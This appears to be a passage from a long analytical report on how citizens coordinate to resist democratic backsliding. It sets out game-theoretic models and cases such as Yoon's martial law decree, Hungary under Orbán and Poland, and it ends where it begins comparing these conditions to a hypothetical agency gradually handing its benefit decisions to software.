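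Citizens may also be unsure why they are badly off. To study this separately from coordination, Fearon uses a model with one citizen who can depose the ruler alone. If the ruler gives her *x*, she receives it with probability α, and otherwise has bad luck and gets nothing. When she gets nothing, she can't tell whether the ruler gave her nothing or she was unlucky. To deter him from withholding her share, she has to rebel whenever she gets nothing, even if he has done nothing wrong.

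This lowers her payoff in two ways. Suppose *v* is 100, δ is 0.9, α is 0.8 and rebellion costs 10. If she could see the ruler's choice, she could average 72 per period. When she can't, an honest ruler still loses office one time in five, which makes office worth less to him, so she must let him keep a larger share. That reduces her average to 57.6, and the cost of rebelling, on average one period in five, brings it down to 55.6. Fearon's draft does not finish its proof that she can do no better.

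If she can instead announce "Leave" or "Stay" after seeing how she has fared, the ruler steps down when told to, because he knows she would rebel if he didn't. This election spares her the loss from rebelling, and her average returns to 57.6. But it doesn't help her tell bad luck from bad government, so honest rulers still lose office in bad years. The gain is small here because the loss from rebellion is only 10, and it would be larger where rebellion means civil war.

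The published version, *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2011), examines two threats to this solution. One is that a faction controlling the army may prefer to fight after losing a vote. A party system in which today's losers may win later can prevent this, though voters then have less control over what politicians do. The other is subtle fraud. If citizens receive different signals about whether the count was honest, they again have only private information, now about the election itself. An organisation that can observe and announce how discontented people are may give the incumbent a reason to prefer fair elections.

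Election monitors may play a similar role. The 2006 draft reports a study by Susan Hyde of Armenia's 2003 presidential election. Monitors visited polling stations more or less at random, and in the first round the incumbent received almost 6 per cent less on average at the stations they visited. This suggests that monitors deter fraud where they are present, though it doesn't show that their reports help citizens to coordinate. Fearon also cites a warning from Thomas Carothers that many monitoring groups can send confused signals, and that "free and fair" is a matter of judgement.

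The broader evidence for the theory is indirect. About a third of countries were democracies in 1989, and almost half were in 1992. Of the 31 transitions in those years, 18 took place outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Fearon finds it very unlikely that so many countries reached some threshold of income or equality at once, and thinks it more plausible that people saw citizens elsewhere coordinate and did the same. He does not claim that his models explain this spread. The end of the Cold War also cost many dictatorships their foreign support, which could account for much of the clustering.

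### Why 50 per cent can be a line

An incumbent who gets 49.9 per cent of the vote is about as popular as one who gets 50.1, so why should citizens protest if the first stays in office but not if the second does? *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta 2013) answers this with a model in which an election is only a public signal of the incumbent's popularity, and winning or losing has no other effect on anyone's payoff.

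The players are an incumbent and a very large number of citizens. Each citizen knows how much she likes the incumbent, which tells her a little about what others think. Everyone then sees the election result, which reflects the incumbent's popularity imperfectly. The incumbent yields or stands firm, and if the incumbent stands firm, the citizens decide whether to protest. Each citizen prefers to protest only if she dislikes the incumbent enough, and less dislike is enough when she expects a large crowd, because larger crowds are safer. Little and colleagues illustrate this with a report that Syrian snipers had orders to shoot ten people at each protest.

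If the election result is a precise guide to popularity and citizens are not too polarised, there can be two equilibria after a close vote. In one, most people expect a huge protest and so join it, and in the other they expect a small one and stay at home. Popularity alone doesn't determine which occurs, but a legal threshold can, because everyone knows that the mark is 50 per cent and expects others to act on it. An incumbent who falls short then expects a huge protest and leaves before it starts. The threshold is a focal point, like noon in Schelling's problem of choosing when to meet, and it can survive changes in how hard or risky it is to protest.

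If the election result is a poor guide, each citizen has to rely more on her own feelings and on earlier impressions of the incumbent. There is then only one equilibrium, so the law cannot affect which one occurs. An unpopular incumbent may still fall, but the vote share below which she falls depends on factors such as the danger of protesting, and it usually differs from 50 per cent. Little and colleagues call this "semi-democratic" turnover. Incumbents in this position often wait to see how large the protest is before deciding whether to leave. Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and Eduard Shevardnadze in Georgia both claimed victory and left only after crowds had gathered, whereas George H. W. Bush and Nicolas Sarkozy conceded at once.

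In the model, citizens who knew each other's views perfectly could coordinate on an arbitrary line, such as a random number, because each would follow it if the others did. But when they are uncertain about each other's views, they ignore a number that tells them nothing about how others feel. A line must therefore be conspicuous, and when it is crossed, people must already have a fairly good idea that others are ready to act.

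### Steps that citizens tolerate

Cancelling an election is a clear signal, but Fearon observes that elected rulers often undermine democracy "in steps any one of which is too small to provide a clear signal". They may ban one opponent or pack the electoral commission a member at a time. Fearon doesn't model such a sequence. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard finds from sixteen cases that abuses divide and disorient the opposition because they are incremental. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, find that defenders of democracy often disagree about how urgent the situation is.

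Several political scientists have since built models of this process. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compares them in a common framework with an incumbent, an electorate, and a "restrainer", such as a court or opposition party, that can try to block the incumbent. The electorate in this framework is a single actor, so when it tolerates a step towards autocracy, the reason must be something other than a failure to coordinate.

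One possible reason citizens tolerate small steps is that the alternative looks worse. *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski, 2023) examines how a catastrophe can come about step by step when the people it will harm do not react in time. In its model, the incumbent can tilt the system a little in every period, and each step raises the chance that he stays in office after voters have turned against him. His challenger may share the voters' views or be an extremist on the other side. Voters who keep the incumbent get better policy now but lose some of their ability to remove him later.

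If an incumbent is popular, voters keep supporting him while he tilts the system in his favor, because they don't expect to want him replaced. If he is very unpopular, he also tilts it, because that is his only hope of staying in office. Democracy is safest when the politicians competing for power are neither very popular nor very unpopular. Voters who support a popular incumbent understand what he is doing and accept it, so a clearer line would probably change little.

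Voters may also be unsure what a reform is for. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025), a government proposes a reform that widens its powers, and citizens decide whether to replace the government. As Grillo and colleagues describe the model, the incumbent may be an ideologue, who wants the new powers only to pass his policies, or a closet autocrat, who wants power for its own sake. Both begin in the same way. Voters want some policy change themselves, and they dislike the reform itself only if it has put an autocrat in charge.

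The following calculation is this reference's own, based on the payoffs in that account. Let β be the amount of policy change voters want and α the probability they assign to the incumbent being an autocrat. If the incumbent will use all the power he gets, and both types of incumbent propose the same reform, voters accept any reform up to 2β/(1 + α). With β at 0.4, they accept reforms up to 0.73 if they think there is a one in ten chance that he is an autocrat, and up to 0.53 if they think the chance is one in two.

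In one equilibrium of the model, autocrats and honest ideologues both ask for the largest reform that voters will accept, so voters can't tell them apart by their proposals. Voters who care a great deal about democracy may re-elect an autocrat and regret it. The model also implies that established democracies are more vulnerable, other things equal, because their citizens find it hard to believe that their own leader might be an autocrat. Voters can protect themselves by accepting only reforms too small to interest an autocrat, but they then give up policies they wanted from an honest ideologue.

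In *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, Grillo and Prato describe a situation in which an attack on democratic norms makes an incumbent more popular because citizens dislike such attacks. Citizens judge him partly against what they expected of him. He first decides whether to challenge a norm, and then how far to go. Once he issues the challenge, citizens expect the worst, so if he partly backs down, they are relieved and give him credit.

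Suppose a citizen has no stake in the policy and loses *d* when the incumbent goes a distance *d* against democratic norms. If he never challenges the norms, she loses nothing and expected to lose nothing, so her assessment of him is 0. If he does challenge them, and she thinks he is equally likely to stop at 0.2 or go all the way to 1, she expects to lose 0.6. If he then stops at 0.2, she has lost 0.2 but feels relief of 0.4. If relief counts as much as the loss itself, her assessment is +0.2, which is higher than if he had never challenged the norms.

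This works only if citizens are uncertain enough about what he wants. In the model, polarisation makes challenges rarer but more severe. Grillo and Prato's opening example is Matteo Salvini, who clashed with Italy's president over a ministerial appointment in 2018, shortly before becoming deputy prime minister. The president won, but Salvini's approval rose by 9 points during the clash. Support for his party almost doubled in little over a year, although his attacks on judges and the president were not popular. Those gains fit the theory, but his positions on immigration could also have produced them.

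If Grillo and Prato are right, a leader could benefit from a well-known limit meant to restrain him. He could threaten to cross it, then get credit for stopping just short. For this to work, citizens would have to treat the threat as harmless once he withdrew it.

Small steps can also accumulate because each one changes what happens if the next is refused. In a model by Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, which Grillo and colleagues summarise, an incumbent asks a legislature for wider powers. The legislature may agree because it might want him to have them in a future emergency. If his authority is 0 and he asks for 0.2, refusing leaves him with 0. Once the legislature has granted that request, refusing a later one for 0.4 leaves him with 0.2.

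The evidence for these models is thin. Of the 37 empirical papers that Grillo and colleagues classify, 27 concern restraint by voters, and all but a few of those rely on experiments. In the usual design, people choose between hypothetical candidates, one of whom has done something undemocratic. Such experiments can test whether a person would give up a preferred policy to punish a violation, but not whether she would notice the violation, because the researcher has described it to her. Only 11 of the papers cite theories whose assumptions match what they test.

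### Rivals who notice

Opposition parties can watch for changes to the rules too. They have lawyers who read new electoral laws, and they don't have to wait for millions of voters to make up their minds. In *Democracy by Deterrence*, Helmke, Kroeger and Paine (2021) ask why parties refrain from rigging the rules when the law lets them. They argue that constitutions are incomplete contracts that leave considerable room for legal manipulation, such as drawing electoral districts to a party's own advantage.

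In their model, two parties have equal chances of winning each election unless the party in office tilts it in its own favour. Both refrain as long as neither has ever done this, but once one party tilts an election, both do so whenever they can. Fear of this can hold both back if neither can tilt elections by much and they are about equally good at it. If one party can gain far more than the other from redrawing districts, it has less to fear from retaliation, and the restraint breaks down.

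This is a much easier version of Weingast's mutual defence, because there are only two players and the party that loses from a violation has every reason to look for one. It protects citizens only to the extent that they share the parties' interests. Two parties could both refrain from gerrymandering and still agree on something that reduced the influence of everyone outside politics.

An opposition party can also raise false alarms. In a model by Miller, which Grillo and colleagues also cover, a rival sees imperfect evidence that the incumbent is subverting democracy and can call on citizens to mobilise. Since the rival takes office if they succeed, it is tempted to call on them without good grounds, especially when citizens are more willing to respond. An incumbent who expects an uprising whatever he does has less reason to respect democratic rules, so a public more eager to defend democracy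 can make democracy less stable. Citizens would do better with a signal that no interested party can manufacture, and a scheduled election date comes close to that.

### The arithmetic of a small step

None of these models asks what happens to Weingast's beneficiary when the ruler divides one large seizure into many small ones. The arithmetic that follows is this reference's own. It uses the condition from the previous section, under which a beneficiary joins the victim's resistance if

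δ ≥ (*g* + *c*)/(*g* + *c* + *s*),

where *g* is her gift, *c* the cost of challenging, and *s* her loss in each later period if mutual defence collapses. In Cason and Mui's version, *c* is 1, *g* is 1 and *s* is 6. Now let the ruler proceed in smaller steps. The gift shrinks in proportion to the loss, so *g* is always *s*/6, but challenging still costs 1. A day's strike costs a day's pay whether it is about a large grievance or a small one.

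| Loss per period from one step (*s*) | Steps needed to reach a loss of 6 | δ required if she expects only this step | δ required if she expects the whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 0.91 | 0.14 |

The third column shows what happens if she judges each step by itself. She will resist a single seizure of 6 if next year matters to her at least a quarter as much as this year. She will let a step of 0.1 pass unless next year matters more than nine-tenths as much. If she lets sixty such steps pass, she loses the same 6 in total, though resisting was not worthwhile for her at any step.

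In Weingast's game, a citizen has no reason to add up her past losses and eventually rebel over the total. A challenge reverses only the current transgression, so resisting would not recover what she lost in earlier rounds.

Patient citizens are harder to defeat in this way. In Cason and Mui's die sessions, where the chance of continuing acted as a δ of 0.875, a beneficiary following this formula would still resist a step of 0.5, and the ruler would need at least 42 equal steps to make each one too small to be worth resisting. But the students in those sessions rarely resisted together even against the full-sized transgression. The formula gives the patience at which resistance becomes worthwhile for a beneficiary who can rely on the victim to resist too.

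Small steps also weaken the citizens' position when the ruler takes from both of them and they meet only once. With a loss of 6, a citizen needed only a little more than a one-in-six chance of being joined to make challenging worthwhile. With a loss of 1, she has no reason to challenge even if she is certain to be joined, since she would lose as much by challenging as she saved. Below that, the game is no longer a stag hunt, because she does better by not challenging even when the other citizen challenges.

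All of this depends on the cost of resisting, *c*, staying the same as the steps shrink. If it fell in proportion, so that *c* was also *s*/6, the required δ would be 0.25 for a step of any size. A petition, a lawsuit or a vote demands much less of citizens than an uprising, so people who have these options can justify using them against small violations. Leaders who start by packing courts and electoral commissions are removing the easier forms of resistance, which leaves people with harder ones such as an uprising.

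The last column shows that the beneficiary may also resist if she believes the ruler will soon impose the full loss of 6 unless this first step of 0.1 is answered. She then needs a δ of only 0.14 to justify resisting at this early stage, which is lower than for the single large seizure because the gift that tempts her is so small.

She doesn't have to be sure that the whole loss will follow. If next year matters to her half as much as this year, she should resist the step of 0.1 once she thinks there is about a 16 per cent chance of it. But she also needs to expect the victim to resist, and he is wondering whether she will. Her suspicion isn't enough, however well founded, because she can't know that he shares it.

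A bright line works by creating this expectation in both of them at once. Suppose citizens have agreed beforehand to defend each other if the ruler commits a certain act, however minor its immediate effect. If the ruler commits it and nobody responds, each citizen will conclude that the others can't be relied on for anything else, and the ruler will conclude the same. Citizens who let the small loss pass therefore expose themselves to the whole of the later one. Their belief is partly self-fulfilling, because mutual defence does collapse if everyone thinks it has.

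The belief can also rest on what the act reveals about the ruler. In Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg's model, voters learn nothing when an ideologue and an autocrat would propose the same reform. They learn that the ruler is an autocrat from an act only an autocrat would want, such as postponing an election without an emergency. A line is therefore more useful if an honest government can easily avoid crossing it. If honest governments often had good reasons to cross it, citizens would either rise up against harmless reforms or learn to ignore violations.

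A ruler who knows where the line is can take a great deal without reaching it. He might move almost to the line in steps of 0.1, and citizens who had agreed to fight only if he reached it would let each step pass.

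## What citizens did when rulers crossed clear lines and when they did not

Some rulers do cross clear lines. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in a television address that few had expected, then backed down about six hours later. Few recent events come closer to the conditions in Weingast's theory. Presidents who outstay their terms, and elected governments that weaken the checks on them law by law, are harder cases.

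### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's constitution allows martial law only in war or a comparable national emergency (International IDEA, *Parliament swiftly overturns president's martial law decree*, 2024). The country was at peace when President Yoon declared martial law. He accused the opposition of working for North Korea. The opposition controlled the National Assembly and had refused to pass his budgets. During the previous period of martial law, the army killed protesters in Gwangju in 1980. Older Koreans remembered the killings, and younger ones had learned about them at school.

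Yoon began speaking at 10:23 p.m. According to Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*, the main opposition party called an emergency session seventeen minutes later, and its leader, Lee Jae-myung, urged all lawmakers to go to the Assembly. Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own party, also called for the decree to be annulled. Newsday (2024) reported that by about 11:15 lawmakers were streaming to the building, while protesters outside chanted that martial law was invalid and shouted at the soldiers to withdraw. A BBC page shows a woman lying in the road to block an army vehicle.

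At 12:24 a.m. soldiers smashed a window and entered the main building, where aides had piled up chairs to slow them down. According to The Korea Times (2024), 190 lawmakers, some of whom had climbed the fence, voted unanimously at 1:02 to lift the decree. Soldiers began to leave over the next hour. Many citizens thought the worst was over and went to bed. At 4:27 Yoon said he would accept the vote.

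Everyone had heard about the same act at the same time, and nobody needed specialist knowledge to judge it. The constitution also gave opponents a next step, because a majority of the Assembly can require the president to lift martial law. They knew they needed 151 of the 300 members, and the Assembly building was the obvious place to gather, like the single house on Schelling's map.

Yoon's party clearly stood to benefit from the decree, but eighteen of its lawmakers voted against it. Lawmakers who agreed at once that the decree had to go still disagreed about whether to remove Yoon. Four days after that vote, most of his party boycotted a vote to impeach him, which failed for lack of a quorum. A second impeachment vote passed the following week with 204 votes, four more than needed, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025.

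The protesters also had other advantages. Only about one Korean in five approved of Yoon before that night. The court that removed him credited the quick end of martial law to the citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. A more popular president with a more willing army might have broken the same rule and stayed in power.

### Presidents who outstay their terms

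A presidential term limit is about as clear as a constitutional rule can be, since it consists of a number and a date, but clarity alone does not reliably stop presidents from getting past one. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) surveyed every evasion attempt since 2000, covering 234 incumbents in 106 countries. According to their summary in Democracy Digest, *How authoritarians subvert constitutional constraints*, about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term made a serious attempt to stay, and two-thirds of those succeeded. Overall, about two in nine stayed.

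None of the presidents simply ignored the constitution. Most of those who tried to stay in office sought to amend it. Others adopted a new constitution and claimed that their earlier terms no longer counted, asked friendly judges to reinterpret the limit, or installed a loyal successor, as Vladimir Putin did with Dmitry Medvedev in 2008. Any citizen can tell whether a president's time is up, but these methods replace that question with one about amendment procedures or whether earlier terms count under a new constitution.

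Versteeg and colleagues found that when presidents tried to stay past their term limits, courts mostly approved the plan. Colombia is a well-known exception, where the Constitutional Court stopped Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010. When attempts failed, it was usually because many people resisted, and the study concludes that opponents may do better to build broad movements than to rely on judges.

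Burkina Faso is the most dramatic of the failures. Blaise Compaoré took power in a coup in 1987. He had parliament remove the presidential term limit in 1997 and restored it in 2000, after protests over the murder of a journalist. In 2005 the Constitutional Council ruled that the restored limit did not apply to terms he had already served, and he won two more elections. In October 2014 his government proposed an amendment that would let him run again, and parliament was due to vote on it on 30 October.

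Huge crowds filled the capital, Ouagadougou, two days before the vote. On the morning of the vote, protesters broke into parliament and set it on fire, which stopped the vote. Compaoré resigned the next day and fled to Côte d'Ivoire.

This did not happen in 2005, when Compaoré got around the same limit. His opponents then had only a legal opinion to object to, whereas in 2014 they had a vote to stop, on a known date in a known building, which fits the theory. But several of the most senior figures in his party had also left for the opposition in January 2014, and a youth movement called Le Balai citoyen (the Citizen's Broom) had spent a year organising. We cannot tell from one case which of these mattered most.

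Burkina Faso also shows that citizens don't always resist a clear violation. One of the defectors, Roch Marc Christian Kaboré, won the presidency in 2015, and soldiers overthrew him in January 2022. A coup is an even clearer violation than a third term, but the crowds that came out in Ouagadougou celebrated it. Kaboré's government had failed to stop years of attacks by jihadist groups, and many people were glad to see it go.

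### When people dispute the count

Citizens have more trouble telling whether a ruler has crossed a line when the alleged violation is electoral fraud. *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Hyde and Marinov, 2014) argues that leaders in new democracies have little reason to hold clean elections, because the losers will accuse them of fraud either way.

Hyde and Marinov's proposed remedy is international observers with a reputation to protect. If respected observers condemn an election, each citizen can expect others to believe the allegation, which makes a joint protest easier. If they approve it, a sore loser finds it harder to get people to protest, so an honest leader gains something from being honest. Hyde and Marinov report that patterns of protest after elections fit this argument.

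This is some of the best evidence that a trusted public verdict affects resistance outside the laboratory. However, observers don't go to elections at random, and a country where they expect trouble may have protests anyway. Many autocrats have also responded by inviting friendly missions that praise whatever they see, so after a bad election citizens may hear opposite verdicts from two groups that both call themselves observers.

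### Hungary, one law at a time

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53 per cent of the vote in Hungary in April 2010. This gave it two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution without other parties' support. The table lists some of what it did with that majority over the next fifteen years.

| Year | What the government did | How people responded | What happened next |
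|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Put Fidesz nominees in charge of regulating the media | Thousands protested in early 2011, and the EU objected | The government made small changes and kept the new regulator |
| 2011 | Passed a new constitution with only its own votes | Tens of thousands protested when it took effect in January 2012 | It stayed in force |
| 2011 | Cut the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62 | Hungarian and EU courts ruled against it in 2012 | The government changed the law, but others had already taken many of the senior posts |
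| 2011 | Cut parliament from 386 seats to 199 and redrew the districts | Opposition lawmakers chained themselves to the entrances of parliament | Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in 2014 with 45 per cent of the vote |
| 2013 | Wrote rules that the Constitutional Court had struck down into the constitution | Several thousand protested | They stayed in force |
| 2014 | Proposed a tax on internet traffic | Tens of thousands marched twice in one week | Orbán withdrew it within days |
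| 2017 | Passed a law aimed at the Central European University | Tens of thousands marched, and the EU's top court ruled against it in 2020 | The university had already moved most of its teaching to Vienna |
| 2020 | Took power to rule by decree during the pandemic, with no end date | Lockdown kept crowds at home | Parliament ended the law in June but passed new emergency powers |
| 2025 | Passed a law allowing police to ban Pride marches | A record crowd marched in Budapest anyway | The law stayed, but police let the march go ahead |

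The internet tax was the only measure that Orbán dropped entirely, and it had the least to do with democracy. People united against it because nearly everyone would have paid and no group stood to gain, which put Fidesz voters and their opponents in the same position. Leaders in Cason and Mui's experiments also met united resistance when they took from both citizens at once. Comparing the tax with the other measures is a little unfair, since a government can give up a small tax more easily than control of the electoral map.

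The measures that did more lasting harm to the opposition affected few people directly. For example, a Hungarian nurse lost nothing she could point to when a 63-year-old judge had to retire. Courts publicly ruled that some of these laws were violations, but only after the judges had lost their posts and the university had moved.

Many Hungarians also supported the government. Fidesz won again in 2014, 2018 and 2022, with between 45 and 54 per cent of the vote. The party's hold on the media and its use of state money made these elections unfair, but the results still showed that millions of people preferred Orbán. In 2014 and 2018 his opponents had a more ordinary coordination problem, because they split their votes among several parties under rules that rewarded the largest. In 2022 six opposition parties solved this by backing joint candidates, but they still lost by almost twenty points.

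A scandal changed the situation in February 2024, when Hungarians learned that the president, Katalin Novák, had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up sexual abuse in a children's home. She resigned within days. Péter Magyar, a Fidesz insider who had been married to the former justice minister, then publicly broke with the party and soon took over a little-known one called Tisza. The pardon was lawful and did not affect the balance of power. But it was easy to understand, everyone knew about it, and people who had voted for Orbán because he promised to protect families were as angry as anyone.

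Tisza beat Fidesz on 12 April 2026. With nearly all votes counted, it had 53.6 per cent to Fidesz's 37.8, according to RFE/RL's *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban*, and a provisional 138 of the 199 seats. PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) puts turnout at a record 79.5 per cent. Some had doubted Orbán would concede, but Michigan Public (2026) reported that he congratulated Magyar surprisingly early in the evening.

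Orbán's own electoral law helped to defeat him. It favoured whichever party came first, and Fidesz had been confident of always coming first. In 2022 Fidesz won 135 seats with 54 per cent of the vote, and this time Tisza won 138 with almost the same share. A government would be much harder to remove if its advantage came from something its rivals could not also benefit from, such as control over who may stand for election.

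### What the election date did

In Fearon's model, citizens need to agree only on what counts as a violation of election rules, and can punish everything else by voting. Hungary fits this fairly well. Nobody had to prove that the retirement of judges in 2011 was a transgression, since a voter could oppose Fidesz over the poor state of her local hospital.

Lorinc Redei, a Hungarian-born political scientist at the University of Texas, told NPR that falling living standards, high inflation and terrible hospital conditions brought Hungarians out to vote. He concludes in Langfitt (2026), *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms*, that elections still matter when enough people are angry. His account is encouraging about elections but rather discouraging about public vigilance, because Orbán might well have won a fifth term in a row if the economy had been growing quickly.

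It is hard to tell whether fear of protest made him concede. He had lost by sixteen points, too much to explain away, and Little and colleagues' model suggests that a result this clear would have made it easy for a crowd to form. But he may also have thought he could return to power in 2030, or that his officials would not have helped him stay. The theory predicts only that a ruler in this position concedes without a protest, which is what happened.

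Poland's Law and Justice party, PiS, won a majority in 2015 and soon took control of the Constitutional Tribunal, partly by refusing to publish a judgment it disliked. In July 2017 crowds in dozens of cities protested against three laws on the courts, and President Andrzej Duda, who came from PiS, vetoed two of them. He signed revised versions in December, when the crowds were much smaller. In October 2020 the Tribunal banned nearly all abortions, which set off some of the largest protests since the fall of communism, but the ban still took effect three months later.

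PiS still came first in the election of October 2023, with about 35 per cent of the vote. Three opposition groups together won 248 of the 460 seats and formed a government under Donald Tusk. Because Poland uses proportional representation, they had been able to run separately, without agreeing on much beyond removing PiS. Turnout was 74 per cent, then the highest since 1989. Unlike Fidesz, PiS had never had the votes to rewrite the constitution, so it could not easily change the rules it had to win under.

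Undoing the damage has been messier. When Tusk's government took over the state broadcaster in December 2023, by a route that many lawyers thought doubtful, PiS politicians occupied the building and accused him of breaking the law. Some of the judges whom PiS appointed under disputed rules are still in place, and removing them raises the same question of legality. After eight years of small legal changes, people could not agree on what to restore, and each side could accuse the other of breaking the rules. In Seoul, by contrast, restoring the previous order meant cancelling one decree.

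In both Poland and Hungary, the scheduled election partly served as a clear line, because it limited how long citizens had to put up with a ruler before they could act together safely. But for eight years in Poland and sixteen in Hungary, rulers got away with almost everything short of cancelling the vote.

### Voters who see the violation and accept it

Some voters notice a violation by their own party and still vote for that party. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) measured how common this is with a nationally representative experiment in which Americans chose between pairs of hypothetical candidates with different parties and policies. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as wanting to close polling stations in areas that supported the other party or to ignore rulings by judges appointed by the other party.

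In Graham and Svolik's study, taking an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's share of the vote by 11.7 per cent on average. The loss fell to 3.5 per cent in pairs of candidates that resembled real elections, where Republicans hold Republican views and Democrats hold Democratic ones. That is enough to decide a close race but not to threaten a candidate in a safe seat. Only about 13 per cent of respondents were willing to punish a violation by their own party's candidate if it meant voting for the other party. Democrats and Republicans were about equally forgiving of their own side.

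Graham and Svolik also studied a real case. Greg Gianforte, the Republican candidate for Congress in Montana, assaulted a reporter on the evening before a special election in May 2017. Many people had already voted by post, so their votes could be compared with those cast the next day. Voters in politically moderate precincts turned against him somewhat, while those in strongly partisan precincts barely reacted, and he won.

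These voters are beneficiaries in Weingast's sense, although nobody has bribed them. Their gift is the policies they get if their candidate wins, and polarisation makes that gift larger. With Cason and Mui's payoffs, raising the gift from 1 to 6 raises the δ at which a beneficiary resists from 0.25 to 0.54. These voters may recognise the violation and still think the other party's programme is worse.

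The experiment may overstate the problem, because voters can object without switching parties. Someone who keeps voting Republican can still sign a petition, call her senator, or vote for a different candidate in the primary. The experiment may also understate the problem, since real politicians usually describe what they are doing as election security.

### Do Americans agree on the line?

Carey, Helmke and colleagues, in *Searching for Bright Lines in the Trump Presidency* (2019), applied Weingast's idea to the United States, looking for violations that both experts and the public recognised. They belong to Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who regularly survey experts and the public. Their data came from the first year and a half of Donald Trump's first term.

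The University of Rochester's *Watching for bright lines during the Trump presidency* found wide agreement about which principles are critical to democracy but little agreement about which ones politicians had violated. Experts saw substantial erosion, especially of checks and balances, but Trump's supporters and opponents disagreed too much about the violations to reach a social consensus.

In early 2026 the disagreement was larger. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) reports that 96 per cent of experts considered it a threat to democracy when Trump told his attorney general to prosecute his political enemies. Approval of this and similar acts was widespread among Republicans, especially those who identified more with Trump than with the party. On a scale of 0 to 100, Republicans rated American democracy 18 points higher than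 Democrats did, the largest gap since the surveys began.

By July the gap had shrunk to about eight points. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) found that 32 per cent of Republicans and 32 per cent of Democrats now described the country as having unfair elections and weak checks on power. These matching figures may not reflect a consensus, because the two groups were probably worried about different things and each may have thought the other was cheating. Only 25 per cent of Republicans thought elections were free of pervasive fraud or manipulation, compared with 62 per cent of Democrats and 81 per cent of experts. Democrats were more likely to object to the electoral map, and only 13 per cent of them thought district boundaries gave neither party an advantage, compared with 32 per cent of Republicans.

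Redistricting shows this especially well because both parties have done it. Texas Republicans redrew their congressional districts in 2025, outside the usual ten-year cycle, and California Democrats responded with a new map of their own. In the July survey, 80 per cent of Democrats thought their districts were fair in states where Democrats had attempted mid-cycle redistricting, but only 33 per cent did in states where Republicans had. Among Republicans, the figures were 86 per cent where their own party had attempted it and 48 per cent where Democrats had. Yet most people in both parties disapproved of the practice in general, and Republican approval had fallen from 52 to 34 per cent in ten months.

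People may learn to dislike a tactic once their opponents use it too. That could help Americans agree on a line, although they would then have to apply it to their own states.

Brendan Nyhan, one of the directors of Bright Line Watch, told Langfitt that most experts had expected prominent Republicans to deny the legitimacy of the November 2026 midterm results. Instead Trump accepted a Democratic victory, and Nyhan thinks that its size made it hard to deny. In 2020, when some 43,000 votes in three states decided the presidency, Trump refused to concede and most Republican members of the House voted to reject some of the results. The legal rule for winning was equally clear both times, but Republicans could more plausibly tell themselves in 2020 that their side had won.

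As far as Nyhan can tell, voters were rejecting Trump's handling of the economy and the war in Iran much more than his attacks on democratic institutions. Steven Levitsky, a political scientist at Harvard, gives much of the credit to lawyers and courts, which blocked many of the administration's attempts to change how the election would work. Levitsky's account fits poorly with the finding that courts rarely stop presidents from evading term limits, but American judges were ruling on dozens of separate measures and did not have to remove a president from office.

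### Violations that never happen

If the theory is right, the most successful limits leave almost no trace. A president who is sure that the country will rise against him doesn't declare martial law, and no newspaper reports that he considered it. Yoon's decree is in the record because he misjudged how people would react. Similarly, the presidents who try to evade a term limit are the ones who think they can get away with it, so their success rate of two-thirds is little evidence of how well term limits work on everyone else. Some of the six in nine who left quietly may have been tired, but others were probably afraid of what would happen if they stayed.

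Trump's case shows how hard it is to tell whether a clear rule has deterred a ruler. He talked for months about a third term, which the US Constitution forbids in a single sentence, then acknowledged in late 2025 that he was not eligible. The clarity of the rule may have deterred him, but he may equally have been joking from the start, or his advisers may have told him that state officials would keep him off the ballot.

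Bermeo found that executive coups became rarer as aggrandizement spread. We would expect this if citizens and foreign governments had become good at punishing obvious violations, because rulers would then switch to ones that are harder to see. If so, clear lines have partly changed how rulers take power without reducing their desire to take it.

When rulers crossed a line and lost, someone on their own side had usually turned against them. Eighteen lawmakers from Yoon's party voted to lift martial law, Compaoré's party had split nine months before he fell, and Magyar had been part of the system he defeated. Levitsky expects some Republicans to begin defecting from Trump now that he is weaker. Weingast's game is about beneficiaries like these, and a clear violation seems to help partly by giving them a respectable moment to leave.

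The causation may also run the other way, since insiders tend to leave a ruler who already looks likely to lose. South Korea is the best evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. Han Dong-hoon called for the decree's annulment within the first hour, when soldiers were still on their way to the Assembly and nobody knew who would win.

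## How far AI-driven loss of influence meets the conditions for coordination

Han had a president to oppose, a decree to annul and a building where other lawmakers were gathering, but someone who objects to losing influence to AI systems may have no equivalent of these. No published work seems to apply Weingast's game to gradual disempowerment, so the comparison below is this report's own, though most of its steps draw on published arguments.

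For citizens to resist together, someone must be responsible for the transgression, and he must be a person who would hold back if he expected resistance. He has to do something at a definite time, and citizens have to see it, know that others see it, and agree that it is a violation. He must not have bought off too many of them. Citizens also need enough leverage to win.

### One agency over ten years

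A hypothetical agency pays disability and housing benefits and has a long backlog of claims. Over ten years it hands most of its decisions to software, although the law still requires an official to sign each one.

| Year | What the agency does | What people gain | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys software that finds missing information on claim forms | Fewer forms come back | Almost nothing |
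| 2 | Has the software recommend a decision, which a caseworker checks | Similar cases get similar answers | Some of the caseworker's own judgement |
| 4 | Has each caseworker sign 400 recommendations a day | Claimants hear within a day instead of six weeks | An official who has read the file |
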